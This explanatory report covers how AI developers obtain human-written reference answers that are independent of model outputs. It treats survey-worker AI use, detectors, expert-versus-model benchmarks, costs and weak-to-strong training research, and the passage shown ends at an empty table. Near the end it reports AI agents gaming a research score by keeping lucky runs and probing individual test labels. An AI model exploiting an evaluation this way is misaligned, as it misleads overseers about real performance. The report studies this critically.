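The 2023 estimates come from one task that suits language models well. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people about their use of AI across surveys, and 34% reported using it to help answer open-ended questions. According to Stanford's business school, the sample was about 800 Prolific users, and 40% had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development tested Prolific participants and found that 45% appeared to paste chatbot text into an answer box. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from *Nearly half of online survey responses may come from AI, study finds*, a second-hand account of a New Scientist article.

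By contrast, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that AI-assisted submissions are uncommon but that researchers routinely approve them. For the paper, they surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants in the United States, Britain and Canada in July 2026.

Few people like to admit to cheating, so Sehgal and colleagues asked only 504 of the participants directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which ones. Some lists include the sensitive statement and others don't, and the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people for whom that statement is true.

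High rates of AI use among people and low rates among submissions can both be correct. Someone who takes seven surveys a day and uses AI for one of them each month counts as an AI user in a survey about lifetime use, but only about 1 in 210 of her submissions involves AI. A developer who buys reference answers needs the rate per answer for a task as long and tedious as the one the developer is offering. The summarizing experiments from 2023 used a task closer to this work, although the tools and habits they measured are out of date.

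### How reliable detectors are

Prolific now has an authenticity check of its own. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), it flagged all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and none of the 124 that people had. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, works at Prolific. With samples of this size, the check could still miss up to about 2.4% of AI-completed surveys or wrongly flag up to about 2.4% of human ones. If AI completes one survey in 50 and the check wrongly flags 2% of human ones, about half of the surveys it flags will have been completed by people.

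Catching a chatbot that fills in a whole survey is also a different problem from catching a person who reads an AI answer on her phone and types her own version. In the second case, the mouse movements, the typing and most of the words come from a person.

Some methods estimate how much of a collection is AI-written without identifying which texts are, so a developer who used one still wouldn't know which answers to remove. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) tested one such method on sets of press releases with known shares of AI text. The estimates ranged from 2.1% to 2.9% for sets with none and were about 27% for sets with 25%. Errors of 2 or 3 points wouldn't hide a problem as large as the one on Mechanical Turk, but they would make it hard to tell a clean dataset from one with a few AI answers.

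Removing suspicious answers only partly solves the problem. Suppose 160 of 1,000 answers are AI-written, and a detector catches 60% of them but also flags 5% of the human ones. The developer throws out 96 AI answers and 42 human ones. Of the 862 that remain, 64 (about 7%) are AI-written. These look the most human, so running a similar detector again will find few of them. The 42 discarded human answers may come disproportionately from people who naturally write like a chatbot.

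### Rewriting at data vendors

Some commercial writers see a model's answer without breaking any rule, because it comes with the task. Scale AI says its fine-tuning tasks are meant to provide source data or improve a model's response. It calls the human-written answer in each task the optimal response, and the model's response beside it can have ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and tone.

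Scale AI doesn't specify in this documentation whether the writer sees the model's response before starting. If the same person rates that response and then writes a better one, she has read it closely, even if she reuses none of its sentences. The mark for rewritten responses therefore identifies some exposed writers but doesn't show that the others worked from the question alone. A buyer who wants unexposed answers would need to require that the model's response stay hidden until the writer has submitted hers, and ask for a record of when she submitted it and when the response was shown to her.

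The task data also identifies which model produced the response. If it wasn't the model in training, the writer hasn't been influenced by the output her answer will later correct. But two developers' models can still influence each other's training data, just as oracles can influence each other when each one's readers see the other's forecasts.

### Everyday exposure

A writer may follow every rule and still have spent years reading AI-written text. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that this share more than doubled between 2023 and February 2026, although the question's wording changed in the last survey.

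Dolly offers an early sign of this influence. Its dataset was supposed to be independent of ChatGPT, but the employees wrote their answers only a few months after ChatGPT's release. Conover said on Latent Space that many of these answers were in the style people want from an AI assistant, because the public had learned from ChatGPT what to expect. For example, an answer about how to build a campfire was four paragraphs long.

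This is one engineer's impression, and people may write long, helpful answers because they know they are writing for an assistant, whether or not they have used one. Counts of words that chatbots favor would be more objective, but in written text they don't distinguish people who picked up the words from people who pasted them. Unscripted speech would be better evidence because people can't paste text into it. If such words became more common in speech after 2022 while their synonyms didn't, the most likely explanation would be that people had picked them up.

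Even clear evidence of this kind would concern style. Someone can pick up a verb that chatbots use often and still hold the same views on taxes or vaccines. If an employee writes a neat, assistant-like answer that names Rio de Janeiro as Brazil's capital, the mistake has nothing to do with the style. To show that everyday use changes judgments, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use AI more or less for some months, then ask both groups the same questions of fact and value. Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't be enough, since people who choose to use AI a lot probably differed from the others beforehand. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle the question, because their AI had instructions to change people's minds.

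The importance of borrowed style depends on how the developer uses the answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the phrasing along with the content. A score that counts shared words favors a model whose vocabulary the writers have picked up. If a program only checks whether the final answer to a calculation is correct, style makes no difference.

### Supervised rooms, keystroke records and archives

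The most direct way to keep writers away from AI is to have them work in a supervised room without phones or open internet access. This could be practical even for a dataset as large as Dolly. At 15 minutes per answer, the time that WebGPT's demonstrators took, 15,000 answers require 3,750 hours. Twenty people writing eight hours a day would finish in about 24 working days. Supervision does limit who can write, because it would be much harder to bring in a specialist from another country for an afternoon.

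Writers in such a room also need to look things up, but ordinary web search would expose them to the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results. Databricks' rule allowing only Wikipedia suggests giving writers a fixed library, preferably saved before late 2022. They would then lack later facts, and the room still couldn't undo the effects of their everyday exposure to AI writing.

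Keystroke records work remotely and cost little. They can show that a long answer appeared all at once or that someone finished impossibly fast, but not that a writer was copying from a second screen. Retyping may leave traces, such as steady typing with few pauses or corrections, but a writer who wants to hide it can pause and make corrections on purpose. On Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues recorded keystrokes only while the task's page was the active window, so they had no record of anything a worker did elsewhere.

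If the form blocks pasting, some people will give up on AI, but the developer can no longer record pasting, which is the clearest sign that someone is still using it. Veselovsky and colleagues warned of this trade-off and noted that tools were already appearing that could read images or send selected text to a model without copying. The obstacles in their experiment are probably weaker now than in 2023.

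Only an archive of answers written before a particular model's release can completely rule out that model's influence, because the writers can't have seen its output. The right cutoff depends on which models a developer wants to exclude. Models released after Dolly's records were written can't have influenced them, but the writers already knew ChatGPT. The summaries from the 2019 study predate ChatGPT, so they rule out its influence as well.

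Archives have other weaknesses. They contain no answers to questions about later events, and their writers may have been careless or had a different purpose, like the Reddit users whose summaries OpenAI used. If the answers were public, they may also be in the new model's pretraining data, so a good match with the archive might reflect memorization instead of ability.

Old answers may be most useful for checking new writers. A developer could mix archived questions whose correct answers haven't changed into the current work, then compare the new answers with the old. If the new answers are consistently closer to the model's than the old ones are, the writers may be using AI or may have picked up views from it. The developer can't tell which, or whether public opinion has simply changed, unless some of the new writers answer the same questions in a supervised room.

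## Experts writing without AI in 2025 and 2026: quality and price

If a developer keeps its writers away from AI, their answers are independent of the model, but the model's own answers may be better. OpenAI has tested this by comparing its models with physicians and with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. By the spring of 2026, other experts usually rated the models' work at least as highly as the humans' work. It is harder to tell whether the models' answers were also more often correct.

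### Physicians' answers and ChatGPT's

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests AI on clinicians' work in consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and each has its own rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when used inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with its own medical literature search.

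Not every model beat the physicians. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them at 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored lower, at 36.1. But the models kept improving. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 17 points above the physicians' score from April.

OpenAI ran a second comparison, reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), with conversations that it describes as representative of health questions. Physicians again had unlimited time and the internet, and this time OpenAI explicitly barred them from using AI. A separate panel of physicians rated 3,500 responses from these physicians and several models on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above both the physicians and the older models.

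The panel also recorded specific failures, and GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed a warning sign or a needed referral, ignored the local healthcare system, or failed to ask for information it needed. Missing a warning sign is a medical failing, so tone alone can't explain the model's lead. Length may still have helped, because a longer answer can list more warning signs and is therefore less likely to miss an important one.

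Physicians who are allowed unlimited time may also not use it. A physician who earns a fixed fee per answer has a reason to stop after ten minutes. To learn how well physicians can write without seeing model outputs, a developer would have to pay them for long answers and record how long they spent.

### How the tests could favor one side

OpenAI designed and ran both comparisons, chose the conversations, criteria and physicians, and sells the product that won. But The Decoder reports that HealthBench Professional and its data are public, so outsiders can check that work.

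The choice of difficult questions probably worked against the models. About a third of the examples came from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Questions that expose weaknesses in a model aren't necessarily hard for physicians. So the physicians scored lower in April even though they may have had an advantage. Because of this selection, neither score measures performance on ordinary questions.

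The rubrics may have worked the other way, by favoring complete answers over short ones. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks which painkiller to use for a sore back. Suppose also that the rubric gives 5 points for warning against ibuprofen, 3 for suggesting paracetamol with the correct maximum dose, and 2 each for asking about liver disease, listing signs of bleeding, explaining when back pain is urgent, and using plain language. A physician who writes three clear sentences about the two drugs scores 10 of 16 points, or 63%. A model that covers everything but gets the maximum dose wrong scores 13, or 81%, even though its answer is more dangerous. A rubric can prevent this by subtracting points for serious errors, but someone has to foresee those errors and decide how many to subtract for each.

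Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a list of grading criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes HealthBench Professional in a wider set of medical tests, reports the benchmark's length-adjusted score because length can influence automated grading. OpenAI warns against comparing its results with those in Anthropic's documents because they come from a different scoring procedure.

Physicians with unlimited time earned less than half the available points on criteria that physicians had developed. They may have left out important things, or the physicians who wrote the rubrics may have wanted more than a good doctor would normally write. OpenAI says that in its wider health work, physicians review model responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. Reviewers who get used to long model responses may come to expect as much coverage from any answer. If the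 rubrics for HealthBench Professional were written this way, the test judged answers from physicians who had not seen model outputs by a standard that such outputs had helped shape.

### Why OpenAI reviews far more answers than it commissions

OpenAI uses physicians mainly as reviewers. More than 260 physicians from 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 model responses, and OpenAI says their feedback informs how ChatGPT responds. The blind-writing comparison included only 3,500 responses, many of them from models. The answers physicians wrote without AI serve as a baseline for comparison.

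This makes sense if the panel's ratings are right. A developer gains little by teaching a model to imitate answers worse than its own, while a reviewer can point out a missed warning sign in a response that is otherwise better than what she would write. But if the model's explanations become more persuasive, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers could miss the same mistake in all 700,000 reviews.

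A developer could use the small set of unexposed answers to help detect this, by looking for questions on which several physicians, working alone, agree with each other and disagree with the model. Those questions deserve a careful check even if a panel prefers the model's answer. Using the set to judge whose answers are better would be a mistake.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

A less accurate model can win most comparisons because preferences depend on many things besides accuracy. Suppose a physician's answers are correct 90% of the time and a model's 85%, with unrelated errors. A judge has a 50% chance of noticing each error and prefers the answer in which she notices fewer. When she notices equally many in both, she chooses the model's answer 75% of the time because it is clearer and more detailed.

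| | Share of questions | How often the judge prefers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 76.5% | 75% |
| Only the physician correct | 13.5% | 37.5% |
| Only the model correct | 8.5% | 87.5% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 62.5% |

Overall, the judge prefers the model's answer 71% of the time, even though the model makes 50% more errors. If she noticed every error, the figure would fall only to about 67%, because on most questions both answers are correct and she chooses based on style. A high preference rate therefore doesn't establish which side is more accurate.

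The numbers are invented, and nothing in OpenAI's tests shows that its models were less accurate than the physicians. The panel in the second comparison rated accuracy separately, which is better than asking only for an overall preference, but an accuracy rating is still an opinion formed after reading the answer. The same is true of the prelaunch trial of ChatGPT for Clinicians, in which doctors tested 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Doctors noticed a problem in the remaining responses, about 28, but any errors they overlooked were counted as safe and accurate.

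For 355 examples, three doctors each specified the correct sources, and The Decoder reports that the product cited those sources more often than human doctors did. This comes closer to an independent answer key than the rest of the evidence, because the doctors' choice of sources doesn't depend on how convincing the product's answer was. But a product with a built-in literature search has an obvious advantage on this measure, and it could cite the right study and still give the wrong advice.

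A stronger test would use old cases whose outcomes are now known. Physicians and the model would both get the information available on the first day, and a biopsy or later diagnosis would show who was right. The test would leave out questions without such outcomes, such as how to explain a risk to a frightened patient. For these, a panel's preference may be the best measure.

### The same comparison in 44 occupations

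OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office work such as price quotes, legal documents and investigators' reports. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a request and a finished piece of work by a professional. The professionals needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These requirements test competence, so a buyer who wants answers from people who haven't seen model outputs would have to add a check for AI use.

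The main results come from 220 of the tasks. The experts estimated that these took them 404 minutes on average, and other experts reviewed the estimates. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human work with a model's, with both unlabeled. They spent 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

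In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5, so judges preferred the expert's work to GPT-5.5's about 15% of the time.

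These are the latest figures comparing models with human professionals. In July, OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's results on a different version of the test, GDPval-AA v2, which scores models using Elo, a chess rating system based on results against other competitors. Brand and Burnham explain that in the version they examined, another AI model does the judging and no human work is compared. Such a score ranks models only against each other, so it can't show whether they are still gaining on people. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, placed the newer GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time, so a newer model isn't better at every kind of task.

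GDPval has the same gap between what graders prefer and what is correct. Human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons, so many verdicts depended on who was judging. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files for errors, cut-off text and poor layout, its win rate rose by 5 points. Part of that gain may reflect better content, but most of the prompt dealt with appearance. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether graders think like a paying customer or judge superficial features.

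A slightly less detailed report and a dangerous diagnosis also count as the same loss in a win rate. When other experts examined cases that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the failures bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23% of the ratings, they thought the model's work was better.

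### Where experts still do better

GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter prompts, 42% as long as the originals, which left out where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the context. Models won less often on tasks that took people longer. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private information or talking to colleagues.

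Humans led by much more on longer creative projects, at least until early 2026. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, such as a 3D model of a set of earbuds or a musical arrangement. The projects took an average of 29 hours. Judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the freelancer's, and in February the best model met that standard on only 4% of projects. Brand and Burnham note that the models lacked some of the usual software, including Photoshop, so part of the gap came from the tools.

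The GPT-5 results are now more than a year old, and the freelance figure predates several generations of models. If experts have kept some of this lead, it would help reference answers less than expected. Most training questions are short and self-contained so that a stranger can answer them without meeting the client, and this keeps experts from doing much of what they do best. A developer who wants professional judgment would need to give writers a messy folder of documents and an unclear request, then record which questions they ask before they start.

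### What experts earn

AI developers often hire experts through companies such as Mercor. In January, Fortune (2026) cited Mercor's claim that its experts earned $86 an hour on average. Later that year, the Swedish news article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS) gave the company's figure as $111 and listed the rates Mercor advertises for several professions. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives a much lower average for the whole field, which includes simple labeling.

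| Group | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Physicians at Mercor | $110–250 |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 |
| All experts at Mercor, average | $111 |
| All AI trainers, average | $31 |

Rates vary widely even within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, based on advertisements in November and December 2026, found rates in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Workers don't always receive the advertised pay, and the top rates may apply to only a few people.

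In much of this work, experts see model output. Fortune describes contractors who grade an AI system's memos and legal briefs with detailed rubrics. In the Swedish account, experts write problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. The rates therefore show what an hour of expert time costs, but a developer might have to pay more per hour for experts to work without AI, especially if they normally work faster with it.

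The ban also needs enforcing. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and has caught some of them using AI to critique AI, according to a spokeswoman cited in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. AI use is also growing among doctors. In an American Medical Association survey cited by The Decoder, 72% of US doctors used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. A developer could recruit from the remaining 28%, but those doctors may differ from their colleagues in age, specialty or attitude to technology.

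### A budget for 10,000 questions

Suppose a developer wants reference answers to 10,000 questions, with two experts answering each one separately. The cost is

*N* · *k* · *t* · *r* / *s*,

where *N* is the number of questions, *k* the number of writers per question, *t* the hours per answer, *r* the hourly pay, and *s* the share of the developer's payment that reaches the writers. Sacra, an investor research site, puts that share at 60–70% for Mercor, and the table uses 65%.

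| Kind of answer | Time per answer | Hourly pay | Writers' pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer with sources | 15 minutes | $111 | $0.56 million | $0.85 million |
| Physician's answer to a health question | 1 hour | $180 | $3.6 million | $5.5 million |
| Professional task like those in GDPval | 404 minutes | $111 | $14.9 million | $23.0 million |

The 15 minutes match the time WebGPT's demonstrators took. The hour for a physician is an assumption that allows for reading and checking, and $180 is the middle of Mercor's advertised range. For the professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate only $361 per answer, which would halve the writers' pay to $7.2 million. But they used each occupation's median wage, which they warn probably understates what such experienced people cost.

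Physicians would also have to compare the two answers to each question. At 15 minutes per pair, this would take 2,500 hours and add $450,000 in pay. If the answers conflict on something important in a quarter of the pairs, and a third physician writes another answer for each of those, that adds another $450,000. The total for the health questions then comes to about $6.9 million, or $692 per question.

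For the same money, a developer could buy about 150,000 ten-minute reviews of model responses, or 15 for each question. That comparison explains OpenAI's preference for reviews better than the absolute price does. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, so all 20,000 answers from physicians would cost less than it pays out in one day. Finding enough physicians may be harder than paying them. If 200 physicians each worked ten hours a week, they would need ten weeks to write the answers, and Mercor's chief executive says that demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply.

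Keeping experts away from AI has also become more expensive as the models have improved. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the work herself if it isn't good enough:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the probability that the model's work is good enough, and *H* the time the expert needs alone. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this made her 1.12 times as fast. If GPT-5.5's wins and ties all count as good enough and the other times stay the same, she works about 2.3 times as fast. By this estimate, a ban on AI now more than doubles the hours for such a task. (The formula ignores the cost of bad work that she fails to notice, which is the reason for the ban.)

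### What the second writer adds

Getting a second independent answer to each question helps a developer estimate how reliable the writers are. If each question has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, two writers who are both wrong will rarely give the same answer. Two writers who are each right with probability *a* will then agree on about *a*² of the questions, so 64% agreement implies that each is right about 80% of the time.

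The same reasoning gives an estimate of the model's accuracy *p*, because the model and a writer agree on about *ap* of the questions. If *a* is 0.8 and they agree on 72%, then *p* is 0.72/0.8, or 90%, and the model is more accurate than the writers. A program can make this comparison for multiple-choice or numerical questions, so nobody has to read the model's explanations. With only one writer per question, the developer would know that the model and the writers disagreed on 28% of the questions, but not whose mistakes caused the disagreement.

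The estimate fails if people and the model share a misconception, because they then agree on a wrong answer and all look more accurate than they are. It also fails for open-ended advice, where two good physicians may recommend different treatments for good reasons. Such disagreements are worth recording so that the developer doesn't treat either answer as the only acceptable one.

### When unexposed answers are worth the money

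Paying experts to write thousands of training examples without AI is hard to justify in late 2026 for everyday health questions and routine office work. Models do better in the available comparisons, and reviewing their outputs is cheaper than writing examples from scratch. The expense makes sense only if the expert-written examples provide something that reviews can't.

These answers are best suited to a small audit. At $692 each, 500 questions would cost a developer about $346,000, which covers two physicians' answers to each question, a comparison, and a third answer where needed. If the model agreed with the physicians on 80% of the questions, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3.5 points, small enough to detect a large shift between versions. The developer could also have other physicians judge the same questions after reading the model's responses. If their judgments moved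 toward each new version while the unexposed physicians' answers stayed the same, a careful check of a few dozen questions on which the two groups disagreed would help to show whether the model was correcting the physicians who read its responses or only persuading them. The questions would have to stay out of training, and the developer would need new writers from time to time as everyday use of AI spreads.

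Questions about contested values are different because nobody can state a person's view better than that person. If the question is how much risk a dying patient should accept for a few more weeks of life, a panel's preference for a well-written model answer doesn't show what people would have said without seeing it. Professional credentials and price matter less here. Twenty people could each answer 500 such questions, at ten minutes per question, for about $52,000 at the average rate for AI trainers, or $80,000 including the platform's share. Finding a group that represents the people the model will serve costs more.

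The expense also makes sense for questions where reviewers are easily persuaded and slow to find mistakes. In GDPval, graders had less than two hours to judge work that took an expert nearly seven. A long legal analysis or a recommendation on whether to trust an AI system with more authority may contain an error that nobody can find in the time allowed. An expert who works through the problem alone may also make mistakes, but they won't come from the model's argument. For such a question, it may be worth having the full seven hours of work done twice, at a cost of about $2,300 including the platform's share.

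## What a stronger model learns from weaker answers

Experts now score below the best models in some comparisons, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on answers written without AI may be training it on work worse than its own. In experiments, a model trained this way often ends up better than its labels, though seldom as good as correct labels would have made it. The counterfactual oracle gets its highest reward by repeating its labeler's mistakes, and Touvron and colleagues argued that a model can't outperform the best writers it imitates. Both arguments are about a model that has learned its labels perfectly, whereas real fine-tuning uses limited data and a limited number of passes through it.

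### A small model labels for a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by giving a small language model the labeler's job and a much larger one the role of student. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. For a typical language task, the procedure was as follows:

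1. The researchers split a dataset in half and trained the small model on correct answers to the first half.
2. The small model labeled the second half. It had no access to the large model's outputs, so it worked like an unexposed labeler.
3. The large model trained on those labels.
4. A copy of the large model trained on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is called the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

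PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its labeler and 1 for a student that does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. In a side experiment with images, the labeler was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A newer model reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 58%. A more capable student did better with AlexNet's labels, reaching 64.2%, but it reached 74.9% with correct ones, so its PGR was lower, at about 42%.

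Burns and colleagues tested models on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modeling, which used data from ChatGPT's training, it had to predict which of two answers a person had preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
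|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even for very weak labelers, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest labelers, above 40% for some small gaps | Intermediate models, each labeling for the next larger one |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the labels, which added about 10 to 20 points |

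Students beat their labelers in nearly every combination, so training on weaker labels doesn't necessarily limit a model to the labeler's level. But the results were worst in reward modeling, the task closest to how developers use human judgments.

A positive PGR also doesn't show that the training helped, because it compares the student with its labeler rather than with the student before training. Suppose the labeler is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time before training and 70% after it, and the ceiling is 85%. The PGR is 10/25, or 40%, even though training lowered the student's accuracy by 5 points. This happened in chess, where some large models trained on labels from much weaker ones did worse than the same models without any fine-tuning. An assistant that already answers most questions well has more accuracy to lose this way than a freshly pretrained model.

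### Why the student copies mistakes

Fine-tuning rewards agreement with every label, right or wrong. As Burns and colleagues point out, a student with unlimited data should learn to imitate its labeler perfectly, and its PGR would be 0. The students did better because they imitated imperfectly. They had already learned a lot about ethics, grammar and science from pretraining, so they needed the labels mainly to identify the task. The labeler's mistakes were harder to learn because they didn't fit that knowledge.

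Students still copied some of the labeler's mistakes, and they often agreed with the labeler on more questions than it got right. If a labeler is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share a mistake on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. When the gap between labeler and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was over. On the language tasks, stopping training at the peak would have added about 15 points to the PGR, but finding that peak required the correct answers.

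The confidence loss lets the student disagree. For a yes-or-no question, let *w* be the probability of "yes" according to the labeler and *f* the probability according to the student. Let *ŷ* be the student's own verdict, which is 1 if *f* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The student then trains toward the target

(1 − α) *w* + α *ŷ*,

where α sets how much its own verdict counts. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the student gives it 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Early on, the target is 0.8 and the student moves toward the labeler. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.2, and the student becomes more confident in its disagreement.

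With this loss, the student copied fewer mistakes. OpenAI used it to train GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and described the result as typically performing between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But the loss reinforces the student's wrong predictions along with its right ones. It also sets the threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to a paragraph of medical advice.

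### When the labeler is a person

A small model is a convenient stand-in for a human labeler, but it makes different mistakes. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including common misconceptions and arguments for them, so they have had far more practice predicting human errors than those of a weaker model. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than their students copied a small model's, and the finding that larger students copied less might not hold when people write the labels. They also note that human-written answers to many of the language tasks were probably in the pretraining data in some form, which would have made the right answers easier to bring out.

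The kind of mistake a labeler makes matters as well as the number. Suppose a labeler is right on 80 of 100 questions. Eight of her mistakes are random slips, and 12 come from one misconception, such as believing that a certain tax rule applies to everyone. A student that learns every pattern in her labels can avoid the slips but will repeat the misconception, so it gets 88 right. If it would have got all 100 right with correct labels, its PGR is 8/20, or 40%. A student can therefore get a respectable score while copying every systematic mistake. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that, in its framework, a student trained on biased labels doesn't keep getting closer to the truth with more data, and that mixing two biased sources of labels generally doesn't fix this.

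Developers can't avoid the problem just by letting writers skip the questions they find hard, as Databricks did. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, so the harm from skipping hard questions depends on the subject.

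One experiment used real people as the weaker labelers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave five annotators pairs of blog posts and asked which post a man had written. The annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and on only 53.8% of the 48 pairs meant as examples for the model. The model was right about 80% of the time with correct labels and did nearly as well with labels it had generated itself, but it fell well short of that with the human labels. Those labels were barely better than guessing, so the result shows what happens when the labelers are very weak. A physician whose answers are slightly worse than a model's is a much better teacher than these annotators were.

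### Searching for better training methods

Some newer methods use the weaker labels only where the strong model seems to need them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. If the model does, its own answer becomes the label. Otherwise the method uses the weaker label, after adjusting it for consistency with the labels of similar questions. For reference answers, this would mean using human writers only where the model is unsure, which would leave mistakes the model is confident about uncorrected.

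Anthropic has since used AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the task was again to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. A model with half a billion parameters labeled the training data for one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Several of the agents' methods gave less weight to labels that conflicted with patterns inside the larger model.

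The figure of 0.97 is probably too optimistic. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out the correct labels of individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on separate sets of mathematics and coding problems, which is stronger evidence that its gains were real. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance.

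The search also depended on a score calculated from correct answers. Where labelers are worse than the model, a developer has no such score for the questions that matter most. A small set of questions whose answers are established in other ways, such as by later medical outcomes, could provide such a score, but agents with unlimited submissions would soon learn to exploit it.

### Facts the model doesn't know

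Human-written answers can also do harm when they contain facts the model hasn't learned. A writer who never sees the model's outputs can't tell which facts those are. Fine-tuning on such an answer teaches the model to state something it had no basis for, and it may learn to do the same with other questions.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions that Google's PaLM 2 model had to answer from memory. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they took its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

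- Highly known (24%): the most likely answer was always correct.
- Maybe known (23%): it was correct for some sets of examples but not others.
- Weakly known (17%): it was never correct, but some sampled answers were.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was correct. Asked where Benedict is, for example, the model named places such as Louisiana and New Mexico, while the reference answer was Hubbard County.

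They fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large datasets drawn from different groups and tested them on other questions. They reported two sets of results, one from stopping when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and one from continuing for 50 passes.

| Questions used in training | Test accuracy, early stop → 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known test questions, early stop → 50 passes |
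|---|---|---|
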